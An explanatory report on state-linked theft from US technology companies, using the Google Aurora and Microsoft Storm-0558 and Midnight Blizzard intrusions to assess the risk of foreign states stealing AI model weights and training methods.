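# State theft from US technology companies and the threat to AI model weights

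## What an AI company holds that a state could steal, and how state theft is recognised

State theft is the theft of a foreign company's technology by a government's own officers, or by someone else with the government's money or consent. Since 2009, thieves have taken source code, users' personal details, memory-chip designs and hacking tools from US technology companies. The thieves' ties to foreign governments range from close to doubtful.

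AI companies are now a target too, and security researchers worry most about theft of the file that holds a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up most of an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers using enormous quantities of text and other data until the model's predictions are good. Anyone who has the finished weights, along with suitable software and chips, can run the model. This makes the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, unusually attractive to copy. Nobody can directly measure how likely a state is to try this and succeed, so the closest evidence is past thefts from US technology companies.

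### What there is to take

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, treats the weights as the product of every costly input to a model: computing power, training data and the techniques its engineers discovered. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs and, according to RAND, needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

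The price per token does not show the minimum hardware needed to run a stolen model. The file runs to terabytes, more than a single AI chip can hold in memory, so the thief needs at least a well-equipped server, which any state likely to attempt the theft has. A developer normally runs its model on machines it controls, watches for abuse and cuts off offenders. Unlike a paying customer, the holder of a stolen copy can use it unwatched and train it further to remove its refusals.

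A state could also steal training code and methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper, from the layout of the network to ways of cleaning data or running a finished model faster. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

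But a stolen method, unlike a stolen model, cannot be run. One of the study's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A thief who had obtained the core of this technique before its publication could have made every later model of their own far more usable, but only if they could train one, which takes chips, data and good engineers.

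Whether the weights or the methods are more valuable to steal therefore depends on the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that weights give "immediate, deployable capability", while a good method can stay useful across several generations of models. A country with large data centres and strong engineers may gain more from the methods, while a country without them would gain little from the methods and a great deal from the weights. The two overlap somewhat, since someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods used to produce them.

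A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, and most of the staff who use them don't need to copy them. Its methods, however, are spread across laptops, chat channels, slide decks and people's memories, and someone may be able to explain an important one in a few sentences of conversation.

Training data is less exclusive. Developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND notes, so a rival state could gather much of it without stealing anything. Data that a company commissioned or cleaned itself is more tempting, because stealing it would save the state that work.

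Stolen designs for chips and data centres take the most work to use. A chip design is useless without a factory able to make the chip. The plan of a computing cluster, including the software that divides work among thousands of processors, helps only someone who is building a cluster. Either kind of design requires months or years of engineering before the thief benefits, and that engineering may fail.

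A thief, by contrast, can use stolen chatbot conversations simply by reading them. People tell these systems about their health, their legal troubles and their employers' unreleased products. The records would do little to help a state build AI, but an intelligence service could use them to identify critics abroad, find people open to pressure, or collect the secrets of other companies whose staff had pasted them into the chat.

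### Four routes

Network intrusion is entry into an organisation's computers from outside, without permission. Intruders exploit a software flaw or trick an employee into revealing a password, then move through the network until they reach what they want. They can do all of this from their own country, which puts them largely out of reach of American courts.

An insider already has legitimate access and misuses it. The company cannot simply remove that access, because people need it to do their jobs. In 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty specialists, who judged that attackers at all five of RAND's capability levels, including the weakest, could feasibly obtain methods through people and careless procedures. That judgement applies only partly to weights, which are much too large to memorise or pass on in conversation.

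In a third route, the insider sells to a broker, who then sells to a foreign government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues foresee something similar for AI, where a thief who lacks the means to use a stolen method could pass or sell it to someone better equipped. This makes investigation harder, because the insider's messages and bank records may lead only to the broker.

The fourth route is distillation. A customer puts huge numbers of questions to a model, collects the answers and trains another model on them, so that the second model gains some of the abilities of the first. The result is an imitation, and the original weights never leave the company. Distillation is a normal technique when a developer applies it to its own models. Six Chinese companies have used it to draw billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence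 Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US signals-intelligence agency (NSA), cybersecurity agency (CISA) and federal police (FBI).

### How much of a hand the state had

In *Beyond Attribution* (2012), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Healey argued that who carried out an attack and who is to blame for it are separate questions. Healey thought analysts had become fixated on tracing the attacking machines, and proposed a scale of state responsibility instead. The scale runs from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated", according to *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity. A coarser scale of four grades is enough for thefts from technology companies.

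| Grade of state link | What the government did | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Its officers chose the target or gave the orders | Messages between officers and the thief; technical attribution to a state unit, usually with an intelligence assessment behind it |
| Paid for | It gave money or something else of value for the theft or the stolen material | Bank transfers, contracts or gifts that lead back to a state body |
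| Knowingly tolerated | It knew of the theft and let it go on | Messages showing that officials knew, or an intelligence assessment to that effect |
| Merely of benefit | Nothing that anyone can show, though it stood to gain | Ownership records, business plans, lists of customers |

These kinds of evidence are not equally good. Payments and messages tend to come out in criminal cases, where the defence can challenge them in open court. Technical attribution matches an intruder's servers, malicious software and habits to those of a known group. It can identify the group convincingly without showing who commands it, so a government can hide its role by handing the work to outsiders. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, discusses this problem.

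Intelligence agencies keep their sources secret, so outsiders have only the wording of an assessment to go on, and it varies in ways that are easy to miss. In August 2025 the NSA (2025) and its partners wrote of hackers "sponsored by the Chinese government", which points to one of the top two grades. A year later the FBI, the NSA and the CNMF, a US military cyber force, used "China-linked" in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which could fit any of the four grades. The distillation advisory of September 2026 contains the phrase "Likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a hedged form of the tolerated grade, though awareness is arguably a little less than toleration. "State-backed" is no more precise, since interface, a European think tank, applies it to everything from operations a state encourages to operations integrated into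 the state.

A grade reflects the available evidence, so it can be too low. If a ministry orders a theft but the only known fact is that a state-owned firm ended up with the documents, the case goes in the bottom row. Whether an operation legally counts as the state's own act is a further question, and *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), covers the rules for that.

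### Two offences in one Act

The main US statute here is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which creates two easily confused crimes, both concerning trade secrets. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Closely held weights should easily qualify, but weights that a company has put online for anyone to download should not.

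Section 1832 covers ordinary theft of trade secrets. The thief must intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. An individual faces up to ten years in prison. Section 1831, *Economic espionage*, has neither requirement. The thief must instead intend or know that the offence "will benefit any foreign government, foreign instrumentality, or foreign agent", and the maximum sentence is fifteen years. An instrumentality can be a commercial company if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. Both sections also apply to anyone, including a broker, who buys or keeps a trade secret knowing that it was stolen.

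Suppose an engineer at an American AI company copies 300 files on training methods to a personal account, resigns, and joins a private start-up abroad. The engineer wants a share of the start-up's profits and knows that the old employer will lose customers. This is theft of trade secrets, but it is not economic espionage, even if the start-up's government would welcome it. If the engineer had also sent an email the week before promising that country's interior ministry a surveillance system based on the stolen methods, the same copying would be economic espionage as well, because the engineer intended it to benefit a foreign government. The company's security logs would look identical in both cases.

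Judge Vince Chhabria drew a similar line in April 2025 in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom prosecutors accused of taking AI secrets for Chinese companies. As Courthouse News reported in *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), Ding had argued that no foreign government sponsored the theft and that he never handed the secrets over. Chhabria ruled that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure. The benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical rather than economic, but it must go to the government. Intending to help China as a country, or to help oneself through opportunities China offers, would not be enough.

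A conviction for economic espionage establishes what the defendant intended or knew. It need not show that any official ordered, paid for or had heard of the theft, so it is compatible with the lowest grade of state link. Even when a state did order a theft, prosecutors can charge it under laws other than the one on economic espionage. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, lists computer fraud, wire fraud and acting as an unregistered foreign agent among the options.

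The Act is poorly suited to distillation. Civil suits under it depend on whether someone used "improper means", which the Act defines to include misrepresentation but exclude reverse engineering. A company that poses as many ordinary customers to copy a model's abilities is arguably engaged in both misrepresentation and reverse engineering.

Proving a case against a state-owned company has been much harder than convicting an individual. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), a law firm's account, follows the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise, Pangang Group, under the Act. According to the indictment, Chinese officials enlisted Walter Liew, a California engineer, to obtain a process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, from the American chemical company DuPont. Liew recruited DuPont employees and, between 1998 and 2011, carried out contracts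 worth roughly $28 million with the Pangang Group companies. He was sentenced to fifteen years in 2014. The companies spent more than a decade disputing whether prosecutors had properly served them with a summons and whether they had sovereign immunity. Their trial opened on July 7, 2026. Six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason, so the companies' trial ended without a verdict on the allegation that officials directed the scheme.

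### Thefts that nobody reports

According to prosecutors, the DuPont scheme ran for thirteen years before the first indictment. Copying leaves the original in place, so an owner may not notice that a secret has been stolen. An owner who notices may prefer to keep quiet, and a government that learns of a theft through its own spying has good reason to protect its source. The public record therefore contains only thefts that someone detected and disclosed, so estimates based on it of how often states succeed may be too low.

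When RAND compiled a list of ways to steal model weights, it looked for evidence that attackers had used each technique against real computer systems. It found no public evidence for a small number of advanced techniques that some states use, but several experts told it that real attacks had taken place, and RAND kept them on the list. The 32 people it interviewed for the study included six national security officials who specialise in information security, so the testimony deserves some weight. However, it covers attacks on digital systems in general and does not show whether any AI company was attacked this way.

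## The Chinese intrusion into Google, 2009–2010

In Operation Aurora, attackers broke into the networks of Google and other large companies in 2009. Google discovered the intrusion in mid-December and disclosed it on January 12, 2010, in *A new approach to China*, a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. The post described a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" that originated in China and resulted in the theft of intellectual property. The security company McAfee named the operation after the word "Aurora", which it found in one of the attackers' files.

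Few companies admitted to such losses at the time. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, recalled in a speech that other victims of Aurora either had not discovered the attack or had not wanted to disclose it (Walker, 2022). Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, thinks the company's openness allowed others to come forward (Security Boulevard, *Hacking Google*, 2022). But Drummond's post was short and did not identify the stolen secrets. Much of the familiar story of Aurora comes instead from outside investigators and anonymous newspaper sources.

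### From one message to the source code

The attack on Google began with a message to one employee, which linked to a web page that installed malicious software. Adkins and colleagues noticed the attack on December 14, 2009, according to Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022), which summarizes a series Google made about its own security teams.

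The page exploited a zero-day, a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet released a fix, in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. According to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"*, the page installed a program that let remote attackers view, create and change information on the computer. McAfee added that a memory protection, on by default in Internet Explorer 8, could stop the only exploit then known. According to Cybereason's *Malicious Life Podcast*, a researcher had reported the flaw in about August 2009, and Microsoft had scheduled a fix for half a year later. Someone had been working on a way to exploit it since April.

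*"Aurora" Response Recommendations* (Stamos, 2010), which draws on investigations by the security firm iSEC Partners for several victims, describes how the attackers usually extended their access beyond the first infected computer. The malicious program contacted a server that the attackers controlled. They then used administrator credentials from the infected machine to gain more control over the company's Windows network, and targeted the server that held its password database. They could crack those passwords on their own computers. With a cracked password or a fake account they had created, they could log in through the company's VPN, which staff use to work from outside the office, and appear to be employees.

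The attackers left software running in the background until an administrator logged in, then captured the scrambled form of the password. All of iSEC's clients in these cases had antivirus software, but it prevented none of the break-ins. Stamos did not consider any of the techniques particularly novel, but most companies could not match the skill and tenacity of the people using them.

Stamos was describing a pattern across victims. The most detailed account of what happened inside Google comes from an anonymous person with direct knowledge of its investigation, who spoke to *The New York Times*. According to The Register's *Cyberattack lifted Google password system code, says report* (2010), which relays that account, the employee who clicked on the link worked in China and received it through Microsoft's Messenger program. From that computer the attackers reached the machines of a critical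 group of developers at Google's headquarters in California, and eventually a store of source code. They also got into Moma, an internal directory of what employees were working on, and seemed to have precise information about the developers they wanted. The Washington Times (2010) similarly reported that the wider campaign involved very few infections and months of research into people with high-level access to data such as source code.

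Drummond did not say when the attackers first got in, so it is unclear how long Google took to detect them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program* reports that they copied the code over two days at the end of 2009. If so, Google probably noticed within weeks after the theft.

### Source code stores as a target

A company's programmers copy code from a central store, called a source code management system, and submit their changes to it. According to CRN's *RSA*, George Kurtz of McAfee said that many organisations guarded their financial systems tightly but left these stores "broadly accessible" to anyone already inside the network. His colleague Dmitri Alperovitch called them "wide open" in a *Wired* article reposted by All About Jazz, though he thought they held most of these companies' crown jewels.

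An intruder who reached such a store could alter the code as well as copy it. This could be worse than theft, because the company might ship the intruder's changes to its customers. But Kurtz was describing what the access made possible, and Google mentioned only theft in its post.

Google and many of the other victims used a system from a company called Perforce. McAfee examined it and found that it sent passwords across the network unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts. CRN reported that bugs in Perforce had made the attackers' work easy, but CIO, a trade magazine, wrote that the bugs McAfee found had little to do with the actual attacks. CIO's version fits better with what Stamos found, because someone who has logged in with a developer's password can download the code without needing a bug. Perforce (2010) replied that hackers seeking a company's intellectual property would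 naturally look where the company keeps it.

A code store is also harder to lock down than a model's weights, because many programmers have to copy code from it to do their jobs.

### What the attackers took

Google confirmed the theft of intellectual property without saying what was stolen. Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* later reported that Google had identified it as the source code of its search engine, but Google's January 2010 post contains no such statement.

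Google had evidence that a primary goal of the attackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and it believed they had failed. They appeared to have accessed only two accounts, and to have seen only subject lines and details such as the date the account was created. During its investigation, Google also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of other advocates of human rights in China, some of them in the United States and Europe. Those outsiders had probably tricked the users into giving up their passwords or infected their computers. Google described this as independent of the attack on its own systems, though news reports often merge it with Aurora.

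The report that the attackers stole the code for Google's password system depends on the anonymous source in *The New York Times*. The system, originally codenamed Gaia, controlled sign-in for millions of users of Gmail and Google's other services. The attackers moved the code to machines at Rackspace, a Texas web-hosting company, and from there to an unknown destination. They do not appear to have taken users' passwords. They could not have opened anyone's account with the code alone, but it might have helped them find a weakness in the system, which Google continued to use.

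A third claim surfaced in May 2013, when current and former US officials told *The Washington Post* that the attackers had reached a database of court orders for surveillance of Gmail users. The report, which The Japan Times (2013) also carried, says the database held years of information about US surveillance targets. SC Magazine's *Google hackers wanted to know which Chinese intel operatives were being watched* adds that the records included FISA orders, which a special court issues in foreign intelligence cases. China could have learned from them which of its agents the FBI was watching. One former official pointed out that it would then have had time to destroy evidence or get people out of the country.

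How much the attackers learned is unclear. The same former official warned that the attack could have been a ruse to make US intelligence believe something false (Schwartz, 2013, *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation*). Google declined to comment. The *Post* reported that Google had told the FBI about the database soon after discovering the breach, but refused to let an FBI supervisor who worked on Chinese espionage investigate at its headquarters.

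One named person, David Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, gave the claim some indirect support. He told a conference in April 2013 that attackers had looked for Microsoft accounts under lawful wiretap orders, and called this "brilliant counter-intelligence". Microsoft disputed his account and said that the Aurora attacks had not breached its network. Aucsmith had described the attempt as unsuccessful, so the two statements conflict less than they appear to, but neither is evidence about Google's database.

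If the officials were right, the surveillance records were probably the most useful thing the attackers found. An intelligence service could act on a list of watched accounts the same day, but it would have to study stolen source code before it could use it.

### How many other companies

Drummond wrote in January that the attackers had similarly targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals. A March update, quoted in Adweek's *Google Explains Redirection in China to Google.com.hk*, refers to more than 20 other US companies. Press counts were higher. The Register's *China denies role in cyber attacks on Google* (2010) gave at least 33 besides Google, and Schwartz gave at least 34 in total, including Adobe, Yahoo, Northrop Grumman and Morgan Stanley. The two press counts probably differ only because the second includes Google.

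Stamos wrote in February 2010 that Google had notified over 30 companies and that later investigations had raised the number of possible targets to more than a hundred. But it was difficult to tell how closely the attackers in the additional cases were related to those who attacked Google. *Revealed*, Alperovitch's McAfee paper on a different hacking campaign, gives a lower figure of successful intrusions into Google and two dozen others.

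Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Attackers can target a company without getting in, or get in without finding anything they want. None of these figures shows how many companies lost secrets.

### The case against the Chinese government

Google traced the attack to China in January 2010 but did not accuse the Chinese government of carrying it out. The next day, Villeneuve's *Google's New Approach* (2010), a post for the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, called the government's role unclear. Google's language has since become firmer. Walker described Aurora in 2022 as "attributed to the Chinese government", without saying who had attributed it, and Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online* (2022) calls it a "nation-state attack". Neither text offers new evidence.

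The most direct accusation is in a secret cable that the US embassy in Beijing sent to Washington two weeks after Google's announcement, and that WikiLeaks later published. The cable, U.S. Embassy Beijing's *Google Update* (2010), reports a claim by "a well-placed contact" that the Chinese government coordinated the intrusions and that the direction came from the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership. The claim depends on one unnamed person, and the paragraph that should explain how the contact knew is blacked out in the public copy.

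Press reports on the cables differ on whether Li Changchun, the party's propaganda chief, ordered the operation. Radio Free Asia's *China Denies Google Claims* reports that the contact said he did, with help from Zhou Yongkang, the party's top law enforcement official. Li had supposedly found criticism of himself through Google's search engine. But The Peking Duck's *Wikileaks' China/Google bombshell* quotes a press account in which a source says that Li led a campaign against Google's business in China and, as far as the source knew, had no part in the hacking. The same account warns that the cables contain "some suppositions" that diplomats had merely passed along.

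Technical evidence from the time linking the attack to China was thin. eWeek noted that the attackers had used systems in both the United States and China, and that one researcher had found a Chinese-made algorithm in Hydraq, the malicious program behind Aurora. The algorithm is weak evidence because anyone could have reused it. Google reportedly broke into the attackers' systems to look for proof that they were in mainland China, but a commentator at the security training organisation SANS doubted that such proof would exist.

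In *The Elderwood Project*, a more substantial study from the antivirus company Symantec, O'Gorman and McDonald linked Hydraq to later malicious programs, partly because the code was disguised in the same way. They attributed the attacks to a single group that had used eight zero-days in about three years. They counted only about eight serious ones from all attackers in 2011. They concluded that only a state, state-backed attackers, or a large criminal organisation could have had the resources. In 2014, however, Symantec revised its view and suggested that several groups might be sharing the same tools. That possibility makes what the tools' users did later weaker evidence of who attacked Google.

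Beijing denied involvement. A spokesman for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called the accusation "groundless" in Xinhua's *Accusation of Chinese government's participation in cyber attack "groundless"* (2010) and said that China was the biggest victim of hacking. After the cable leaked, a foreign ministry spokeswoman called its claim "ridiculous". In 2013 the Chinese embassy in Washington said it had seen no "hard evidence or proof". A guilty government would probably have said the same things, so the denials are weak evidence of innocence, but the embassy had a point about the lack of hard evidence in public.

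The choice of targets is stronger evidence of state involvement. Ordinary criminals would have had little use for the mail of Chinese dissidents, which Google confirmed the attackers were after. The surveillance orders, if the attackers reached them, are further evidence. Some state involvement is therefore likely, but the attackers could have been officers under orders, contractors or tolerated freelancers. The cable would put Aurora in the directed grade. Without it, the public evidence doesn't show whether the state directed, paid or only tolerated the attackers.

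### What Google changed

Google's security staff first pulled hard drives from computers across the campus to examine them, then cut every employee off from the network and reset all passwords, according to Android Authority. In March 2010, after talks with the Chinese government, Google closed its censored Chinese search engine and sent visitors to an uncensored one in Hong Kong.

Rebuilding the network took much longer. Walker described the old design as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle", meaning that an attacker who got past Google's strong outer defenses had wide access inside. Google began work on a replacement, BeyondCorp, in 2010, according to eWeek. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) set out its central idea, which was to abolish the privileged internal network and move the company's own applications onto the internet. An employee at headquarters then gets no more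 trust than one in a café. Google (2019) explained that access depends on what it knows about the person and the device, and the system checks every request rather than just the first login.

A later *BeyondCorp* article (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explains how this works. Google keeps an inventory of its devices and identifies each one by a cryptographic certificate. Software continually assigns each device a trust tier, based on factors such as whether its disk is encrypted and its security patches are up to date, and each application requires a minimum tier. A laptop missing some minor patches may still open certain business applications, but one missing a critical patch may reach only the services that can repair it. A laptop Google knows is stolen can be shut out completely.

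BeyondCorp removes one of the easiest steps in the attacks Stamos investigated, where a cracked password and the VPN were enough to get into the network. A correct password typed into an unknown computer should fail. Attackers who take over an approved laptop can still act as its user, but they don't automatically gain access to everything else.

The change was laborious, and six years after the work began, Osborn and colleagues were still describing exceptions for services that could not yet comply. They had also found services still running for no clear purpose after Google had supposedly shut them down. Google says it made billions of dollars in new security investments after Aurora. Part of the effort went into Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' software, and into the Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed attackers. Google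 also began warning users when it saw such attackers targeting them.

These defences do much less against an insider with an approved laptop and permission to open the files, such as Linwei Ding.

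## Chinese and Russian intrusions into Microsoft, 2023–2024

In 2023, a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' mail. Microsoft was still running a consumer login system that was about twenty years old, whereas Google had rebuilt its login system after Aurora. Later that year, Russian intelligence got into the mail of Microsoft's own executives. Both intrusions mattered to other organisations because Microsoft, as a cloud provider, keeps customers' mail and files on its own computers and hosts AI models that other companies have built.

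The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account of the Chinese intrusion. The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, investigates major cyber incidents for the government. It gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully.

### How one key opened so many mailboxes

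When someone logs in to an online mail account, an identity server checks the password and sometimes a second proof, such as a code from a phone. It then issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, which the mail server accepts instead of a password. To prevent forgeries, the identity server signs each token using a secret number called a signing key. *Microsoft hit by storm season*, an account of the case by the security company Sophos, likens the signature to a "seal of validity". Other servers can check the signature with a matching public number, but they can't use that number to create a signature.

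Anyone who copies the signing key can forge a token in any user's name, and the mail server will accept it. The thief needs neither the user's password nor a second proof of identity, because a forged token lets the thief skip the login where the server would ask for them.

The Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked on company and government accounts, which had a separate system with its own keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the failure to September 2018, when the company began publishing the details of both kinds of key in one place. Any program that used this shared list had to check both that a signature was genuine and that the key was the right kind. Microsoft's software library checked only the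 signature, but when Microsoft moved its mail systems to the shared list in 2022, the developers assumed the library checked both. From then on, the consumer key could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them entirely after a major cloud outage linked to that process. It had no automatic system to warn staff when a key in use was too old.

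### The State Department's alarm

According to the Board, Storm-0558 was reading mail by about May 15, 2023. It may have started earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs that it normally kept for only 30 days. On June 15 the US State Department noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day an alarm its security staff had built, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alarm compared the applications opening the department's mailboxes with the ones that normally did so. It had given false alerts before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that same day. The intrusion was therefore detected by a Microsoft customer, about a month after the earliest known access.

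The State Department could build the alarm only because it had paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox. Few, if any, other victims had that licence. The Commerce Department did not, so it could not check past access to its own mailboxes. Microsoft first told it that the intruders had taken data on June 21, but logs Microsoft later supplied showed access from June 6. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice had led it to suspect that the intruders were stealing tokens from phones.

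Microsoft first considered the usual explanations, stolen passwords and infected devices. On June 26 it realised that the tokens were signed with its own 2016 key, although its identity system had never issued them. According to the Board's chronology, Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery two days later. Almost immediately after the key stopped working, Storm-0558 began sending phishing messages to try to regain access to the same mailboxes.

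The intruders had broken into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts around the world, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the victims there were preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing, so China could have used their emails immediately.

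These numbers are small for a group that could have opened almost any mailbox on the service. Microsoft thinks Storm-0558 limited itself to reduce the risk of detection. If so, the number of victims is a poor measure of how much access the key could have given.

### The link to the Chinese government

The Board called Storm-0558 "affiliated with the People's Republic of China", wording that could fit any of the top three grades of state link. Microsoft judged that the operation was meant to serve China's intelligence needs, and the FBI and CISA considered it consistent with a sophisticated state attacker. US intelligence agencies cooperated with the Board, but the Board withheld the identity of many of its sources, so outsiders cannot check its judgement.

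The Chinese state likely directed or paid for the operation, though no public document shows an order or a payment. As with Aurora, the best public evidence is the choice of victims. The group read the mail of officials who manage relations with China and passed over most of the world's business mail.

Google told the Board that it had linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. The Aurora group had looked for login source code and the places where companies kept their keys. If the link is right, some of the same people may have worked on forging logins for fourteen years.

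### How the key got out

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider who copied the key during its creation to an attacker with a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how Storm-0558 got the signing key. A crash in the consumer signing system in April 2021 had produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program's memory. The snapshot should have left out the key, but a software fault let it through. Staff then moved the snapshot from the isolated signing network to a debugging area on the corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that area. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

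Soon after publication, Microsoft realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft still says its leading hypothesis is that operational errors let the key leave the signing network and that the intruders reached it through an engineer's account. The Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when Storm-0558 got the key.

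The intruders did take over the engineer's account. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 infected the engineer's computer while the engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company that Microsoft bought in April 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the infected machine connected to its network. Between April and August 2021, the intruders used a token captured there to pose as the engineer and look for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspects a connection with the 2023 intrusion mainly because it knows of no other time when Storm-0558 was in its network.

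If that suspicion is right, the theft of the key went unnoticed for about two years, and the theft of the mail for a month. The key would also have become much more valuable while the thieves held it, because the 2022 change made it work on government accounts.

The Board considered an unexplained loss far worse than an explained one, because Microsoft could not be sure that it had fixed the weakness the thieves used or that they had taken no other keys. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors in its September account were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers had relied on that account to judge their own risk.

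### The Board's verdict

The Board found that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It pointed to defences that other large cloud providers already had:

| Provider | What the provider does | How it would have hindered Storm-0558 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Records most tokens in a database as it issues them | A forged token would have had no matching record |
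| Amazon | Signs each request so that it authorises only one specific action | The intruders would have had no reusable token to forge |
| Oracle | Requires each customer to have its own pair of keys | One stolen key would have exposed one customer |

The Board learned of these defences in meetings with the providers, all competitors of Microsoft, and cites no tests of their systems. The comparison may therefore overstate the providers' security. The case against Microsoft does not depend on the comparison, however, because regular key replacement alone would have made a 2016 key unusable by 2023.

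The Board made 25 recommendations, some to the government. It suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new cloud features until the company had substantially improved security, and that all providers stop charging extra for security logs like the one the State Department had used.

### Midnight Blizzard and the forgotten test account

The second intrusion began in late November 2023, the same month Microsoft announced its main security reform programme. The intruders, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, used a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024), they kept the number of accounts and attempts low and routed their traffic through home internet connections so that it looked like it came from ordinary users. One password worked on an old test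 account that did not require a second proof of identity.

The intruders used this account, which should not have led to anything important, to find and take over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. Applications in Microsoft's cloud can have their own permissions and use them without anyone logging in. The intruders created more applications, then used the old one to grant the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes. They used that access to read the mail of senior executives and of staff in cybersecurity, legal and other teams.

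Midnight Blizzard first looked for what Microsoft knew about the group, according to Microsoft's own investigation. Former officials attributed a similar motive to the Aurora attackers.

Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. It removed the intruders' access to the mail accounts on or about January 13, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to US financial regulators. In its first public statement, on January 19, Microsoft (2024) said there was "no evidence" that the intruders had reached customers' environments, source code or AI systems.

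Less than two months later, on March 8, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that Midnight Blizzard had used information from the stolen mail to access some of its source code repositories and internal systems. It did not say which code the intruders had reached, and this time it did not mention AI systems. It had still found no evidence that they had breached the systems it hosts for customers. Microsoft was still trying to evict them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024), and in February they had increased some of their attacks, including password sprays, as much as tenfold. Early detection did not end the theft, because the stolen mail helped the intruders find other ways in.

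The state link is clearer for Midnight Blizzard than for Storm-0558. The US and British governments have identified Midnight Blizzard as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, so the case belongs in the directed grade.

### Customers who depended on Microsoft

Storm-0558 got into State Department and Commerce Department mail because the mail server accepted a key that only Microsoft was meant to hold. Neither department had made the mistake that exposed its mail, and perfect passwords and up-to-date computers would not have protected it. Most victims could not detect the break-in themselves. Microsoft had to tell them, and some mistook its warnings for spam. Bacon received an email asking him to change his password, which seemed so odd that he avoided its link and changed the password directly. He learned of the break-in from the FBI about a month later.

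Midnight Blizzard exposed customers more simply, by stealing emails in which some of them had sent Microsoft passwords and other login details. CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive to civilian federal agencies, called the theft of their correspondence a "grave and unacceptable risk". It required agencies to work out what the intruders had read and replace any exposed credentials. When CISA (2024) made the directive public on April 11, it warned that organisations outside the government might also be affected. ITPro's *Microsoft confirms customer emails were accessed during Midnight Blizzard breach* covers a later round of disclosures to customers.

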